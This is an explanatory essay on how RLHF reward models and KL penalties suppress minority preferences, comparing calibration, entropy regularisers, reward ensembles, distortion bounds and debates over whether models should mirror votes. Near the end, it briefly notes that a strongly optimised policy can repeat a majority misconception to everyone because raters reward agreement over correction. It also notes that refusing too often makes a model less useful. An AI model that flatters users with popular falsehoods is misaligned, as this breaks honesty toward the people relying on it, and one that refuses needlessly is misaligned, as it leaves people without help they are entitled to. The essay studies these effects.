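| 70/30 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result and report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, a calibrated reward hardly helps the minority, because the policy almost always gives the majority's response whether the predicted majority is 70% or 90%. This assumes a fully optimised policy, so stopping training early may exaggerate the majority's share less.

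β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Dividing every score by a temperature T changes the policy in the same way as multiplying β by T. Calibrating a reward model after training therefore doesn't give the developer any policy that a different β wouldn't have given. It does tell the developer which β would reproduce the votes.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that a policy trained without any penalty always gives the response with the highest reward, even if its lead is small.

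Setting β to 1 would avoid the collapse but would also preserve more bad responses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that developers can't raise β freely, because a high value keeps the policy close to a starting model that is less well aligned with people's preferences. Suppose 95% of people prefer a correct answer to a flawed one, and the starting model gives both equally often. The policy still gives the flawed answer 5% of the time at β = 1 but practically never at β = 0.1, because the sharpening that removes a minority's response also removes bad ones.

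### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues propose a preference-matching regulariser in place of the usual penalty. In its basic form, it rewards the policy for its entropy H(π), a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. The developer then maximises

E[r(y)] + H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

At the maximum, r(y) − log π(y) is the same for every response, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one response to another would increase the total. Each response's probability is therefore proportional to exp(r(y)). On the 70/30 pair, the policy produces the majority's response 70% of the time, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

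Dropping the starting model is risky for a system that writes text, because there are far more garbled texts than sensible ones. If a good response scores 0 and a million garbled ones each score −10, the policy produces any particular garbled text 22,000 times less often than the good response, but produces some garbled text 45 times as often. Xiao and colleagues also developed a conditional version of their method for language models.

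Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but separate two effects of the usual penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes text the starting model finds unlikely, minus the policy's own entropy. A single β controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a separate weight α, and the best policy becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

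Suppose people vote 70/30 between two responses, and the starting model already gives the majority's response nine times as often as the minority's. The standard objective with β = 1 then gives the majority's response 95% of the time. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it 74% of the time, which is close to the vote but still slightly influenced by the starting model.

Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffered at α = 1 and got the best results from values between β and 1. They suggest noisy votes may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the researchers' training dataset. Much of that disagreement may be random error, which sharpening removes roughly as a majority vote would. Because the votes are anonymous, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is error, so sharpening may also remove a minority's real preferences.

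### What to do with several policies

A developer with an ensemble can train a separate policy on each member. Each policy can then be optimised hard without losing the minority's response, because the minority's member ranks that response first. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use these policies. The system can pick a policy at random according to the members' weights, pick the one that best matches a user's stated preference, show every policy's answer, or merge the answers into one consensus statement.

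The table compares these options with a single Bradley-Terry reward in the running example, where 70% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A. The starting model gives each response equally often, and each ensemble member's policy gives only the response that member scores highest. People score their favourite response 1, the middle one 0.5 and the last 0.

| Way of answering | A | B | C | Majority's average score | Minority's average score | Everyone's average score |
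|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, β = 1 | 53% | 30% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Single reward, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble, random member by weight | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble, merged into the compromise B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble, each user picks a member | 70% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

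Random sampling from the ensemble serves the minority no better than the single reward at β = 1. The ensemble produces the minority's favourite answer more often, but the single reward makes up for this by producing the compromise answer. The ensemble has the advantage of matching the single reward without weak optimisation, so its policies can still eliminate flawed answers.

Letting users choose produces the large gain, but this depends on having ensemble members that match what people want and users who can tell the system which one they prefer. Showing both A and C also gives everyone their favourite answer, but each user has to read the one they like least as well. Merging depends heavily on how the system writes the consensus statement. B is available in this example, but in other cases a blend of two opposed answers could satisfy nobody.

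Sampling does have an advantage that the scores don't measure. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's favourite wins, as its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences. If every annotator had their own ensemble member, sampling a member would be random dictatorship. The guarantee fails when the ensemble is fitted to pooled votes, because each vote can affect the rankings of members that represent other people.

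A developer might instead average the members' rewards into a single scalar and train one policy on it. If the majority's member scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1 and the minority's member scores them at −1, 0 and 1, the weighted averages are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. At β = 0.1, the policy gives A 98% of the time and C 0.03%. Sampling takes a weighted average of the policies' probabilities, whereas averaging rewards multiplies those probabilities together, each raised to the power of its member's weight. A response that one member scores very low can therefore become rare even if another member scores it very high.

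The average also depends on the scale of each member's scores, which pairwise calibration does not determine. If the minority's member scored the same responses at −3, 0 and 3, its ranking would be unchanged and the ensemble would still match every vote. But the averages would be −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the policy would favour C. Two perfectly calibrated ensembles can therefore produce opposite policies, so a developer has to put the rewards on a common scale before averaging them.

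### Tests of what policies produce

Halpern and colleagues used each member of their ensembles to rank the same pool of responses, as a stand-in for fine-tuning a policy on each one. Those rankings don't show how often policies trained on the members would give the answers people want. A direct test would train those policies, sample them in proportion to the members' weights, and compare their answers with the first choices of people who hadn't supplied the training votes.

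There is evidence that changing the penalty makes a policy's text more varied. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF with either Soft Preference Learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They asked each version for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often repeated the doctor's name and the family relationship. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced many strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning, with α set to twice β, added similar variety with much less damage to the text.

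Varied stories are weak evidence of representation, since a model can vary a doctor's name and still give everyone the same answer to a moral question. Doubling α also removes little of the sharpening if β is low. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and assuming a neutral starting model, the policy would still give the majority's response 98.6% of the time on a pair where preferences split 70/30.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on the distribution of human answers, without a reward model. One dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. On one question, 54% of people called education spending a top priority for the government, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose lower priorities. Jo compared the model's answers directly with people's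 using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make the two distributions match.

| Method | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, questions left out of training | 0.13 |

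On new questions, fine-tuning did almost as well as choosing a temperature for each question using the correct distribution, which nobody could do in practice. A single temperature for all questions achieved over half of the improvement. So a policy can learn to reflect divided opinion on new questions without an ensemble, at least when it is trained on the actual share of people who gave each answer and chooses from a short list of options.

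Free answers were much harder to match. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people in their own words. After fine-tuning, the total variation distance on test questions, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match people's, was still 0.67, about seven points lower than before. The fine-tuned model matched none of people's answers on 20% of those questions, compared with about 30% for the original model. Fine-tuning on this dataset also damaged the model's creative writing. Chatbot answers are longer and more open-ended than answers to either kind of question, so the survey result may not carry over to them.

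### Welfare that votes can't reveal

A policy can follow the votes closely and still leave people worse off than they could be, because a vote doesn't record how much someone cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy.

The best possible value is 1. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1 and that each person votes by their own Bradley-Terry rule, choosing y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(κ(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). A high κ means people's choices nearly always follow their utilities, even when the difference is small, so the votes carry little information about how strong their preferences are.

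In one example, κ = 10, the list of responses is long, and just under 32% of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0. The other people value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group nearly always votes for X, and the second votes for it 27% of the time, so X gets half the votes against any alternative. Votes between the alternatives also split evenly. The votes therefore don't distinguish X from the other responses, although X has an average utility of 0.32 and each of the others has 0.07. A method that relies on these votes has to guess, so it will rarely pick X and will lose most of the possible welfare.

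Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person votes once, no method that gives everyone the same policy can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 1.08 for κ = 1 and 5.0 for κ = 10. The bound holds for unlimited votes. It therefore applies to a calibrated scalar, a distributional reward model and an ensemble sampled by weight, because perfect knowledge of every vote share wouldn't identify X. A system that lets users pick their own answer can escape it.

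Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head votes. The resulting policy can still ignore minority preferences. In the running example, it always gives A when it isn't regularized toward the starting model.

Standard RLHF can do much worse. Without a penalty, it picks the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to κ and at most with κ². When the policy has to stay near the starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially with κ. An example with κ = 10 shows how:

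1. Nearly everybody values response Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. One person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the other two at 0.
2. Both X and Y almost always lose to Z, but Y wins 0.025% of its votes against Z and X only 0.022%, because of the few people who love Y.
3. If comparisons with Z outnumber those between X and Y by 100,000 to one, Y gets a higher reward than X, although 73% of people would choose X over Y.
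4. If the starting model almost never produces Z, the policy can't move far enough to reach it. It has to choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y.

Average utility falls from about 0.1 to 0.0002, a distortion of 500. Here the single reward benefits a tiny minority at the expense of nearly everyone else, so the usual criticism that RLHF favors the majority doesn't describe every failure.

The example depends on comparisons that mostly involve a response the starting model never gives. Gölz and colleagues recognised this and left open what happens when responses appear in the comparisons as often as the starting model produces them. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. It finds that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to κB, where B bounds the logarithm of the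 ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. If the two frequencies match, RLHF is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Since B is a logarithm, even a mismatch of 1,000 to one gives a B of only 6.9. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later result explains the earlier one rather than refuting it. It also suggests that developers should collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. But a method can do reasonably well by utilitarian standards and still ignore a minority. In the running example, a policy that always gives A has the highest average score of any shared policy and a distortion of exactly 1, yet the 30% always get their last choice.

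In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) therefore ask for low distortion in every group. Their method gives different users different policies according to groups the developer specifies in advance. The groups can overlap, so a user might be young, rural and religious. The method learns one policy for all combinations without splitting the data among them. With enough votes, it achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

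The method may need a lot of data. For one prompt with four responses and ten groups, it needs about 2.3 million comparisons to guarantee with 95% confidence that no fixed alternative beats the policy by more than 0.1 (the share of votes won minus the share lost) within a group that makes up 10% of users. This figure assumes free choice of policy, and it applies even if the method chooses each pair based on earlier results. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real results can be better, but the method would have to learn across prompts to be useful in a chatbot.

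Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated vote per person and measuring welfare with other ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which means it received about 93% of the utility its best fixed policy would have given, rather than 78%. Few experiments on plural alignment measure welfare from human ratings, as this one does, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The method also requires each user's group memberships when it answers.

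### Whether a model should mirror the votes

Slocum and colleagues defend mirroring with a hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They argue that a model giving the top answer 99% of the time may reinforce the dominant view as people come to rely on language models for information.

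This argument concerns all the answers a society receives, taken together. It doesn't show that an individual user benefits from a randomly drawn answer, and in the running example sampling lowered the average score from 0.70 to 0.58. Mirroring is easier to defend where variety is itself useful, and Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling especially for creative work such as stories and images.

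A utilitarian would maximise average utility instead. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles and society's preferences over them all obey the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Then society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. If everyone has to share one policy, some single response always gives at least as much average utility as any mixture of responses, so a utilitarian has no reason to mirror the votes for their own sake.

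One can reject the theorem's conclusion by denying that its axioms should apply to society. If two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than always giving it to the same person, although the expected total is the same. Sampling is similar in that it gives the 30% a share of the answers. The worst-off rule of Chakraborty and colleagues would go further and raise the minority's average score from 0.30 to 0.50, no matter how small the minority is.

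Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated preferences as the target in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They want developers to aim for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow pluralism only within those limits. People say they want accurate answers, but raters tend to reward agreement over correction. If 70% of annotators share a misconception, a perfectly calibrated reward model predicts that they will prefer it, and a strongly optimised policy then repeats it to everyone. An ensemble would also preserve the misconception, in a member with a weight of 0.7.

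This is a good objection to treating vote shares as the standard for every question. A floor also tests content, which pruning unpopular reward functions does not do. In one of Kazeev and Phan's examples, a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, no matter how many people would prefer the pitch with one.

Someone still has to set the floor, and lawfulness is the hardest part of it to defend as neutral. Kazeev and Phan concede that some laws require a model to omit information and others require it to assert an official view. They propose that the developer disclose omissions where possible and that the model decline to discuss a topic rather than state a falsehood. If the law compels the model to speak, the developer must obey or leave the market.

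Halpern and colleagues also accept limits on mirroring, but warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that apparently neutral answers can be slanted. Most disagreements in preference data, such as those over length, don't involve answers that a floor of this kind would rule out. The floor wouldn't rule out any of the four proposals on income inequality either, so a developer who adopts it must still decide whether to give the most popular one, sample among them or present them all.
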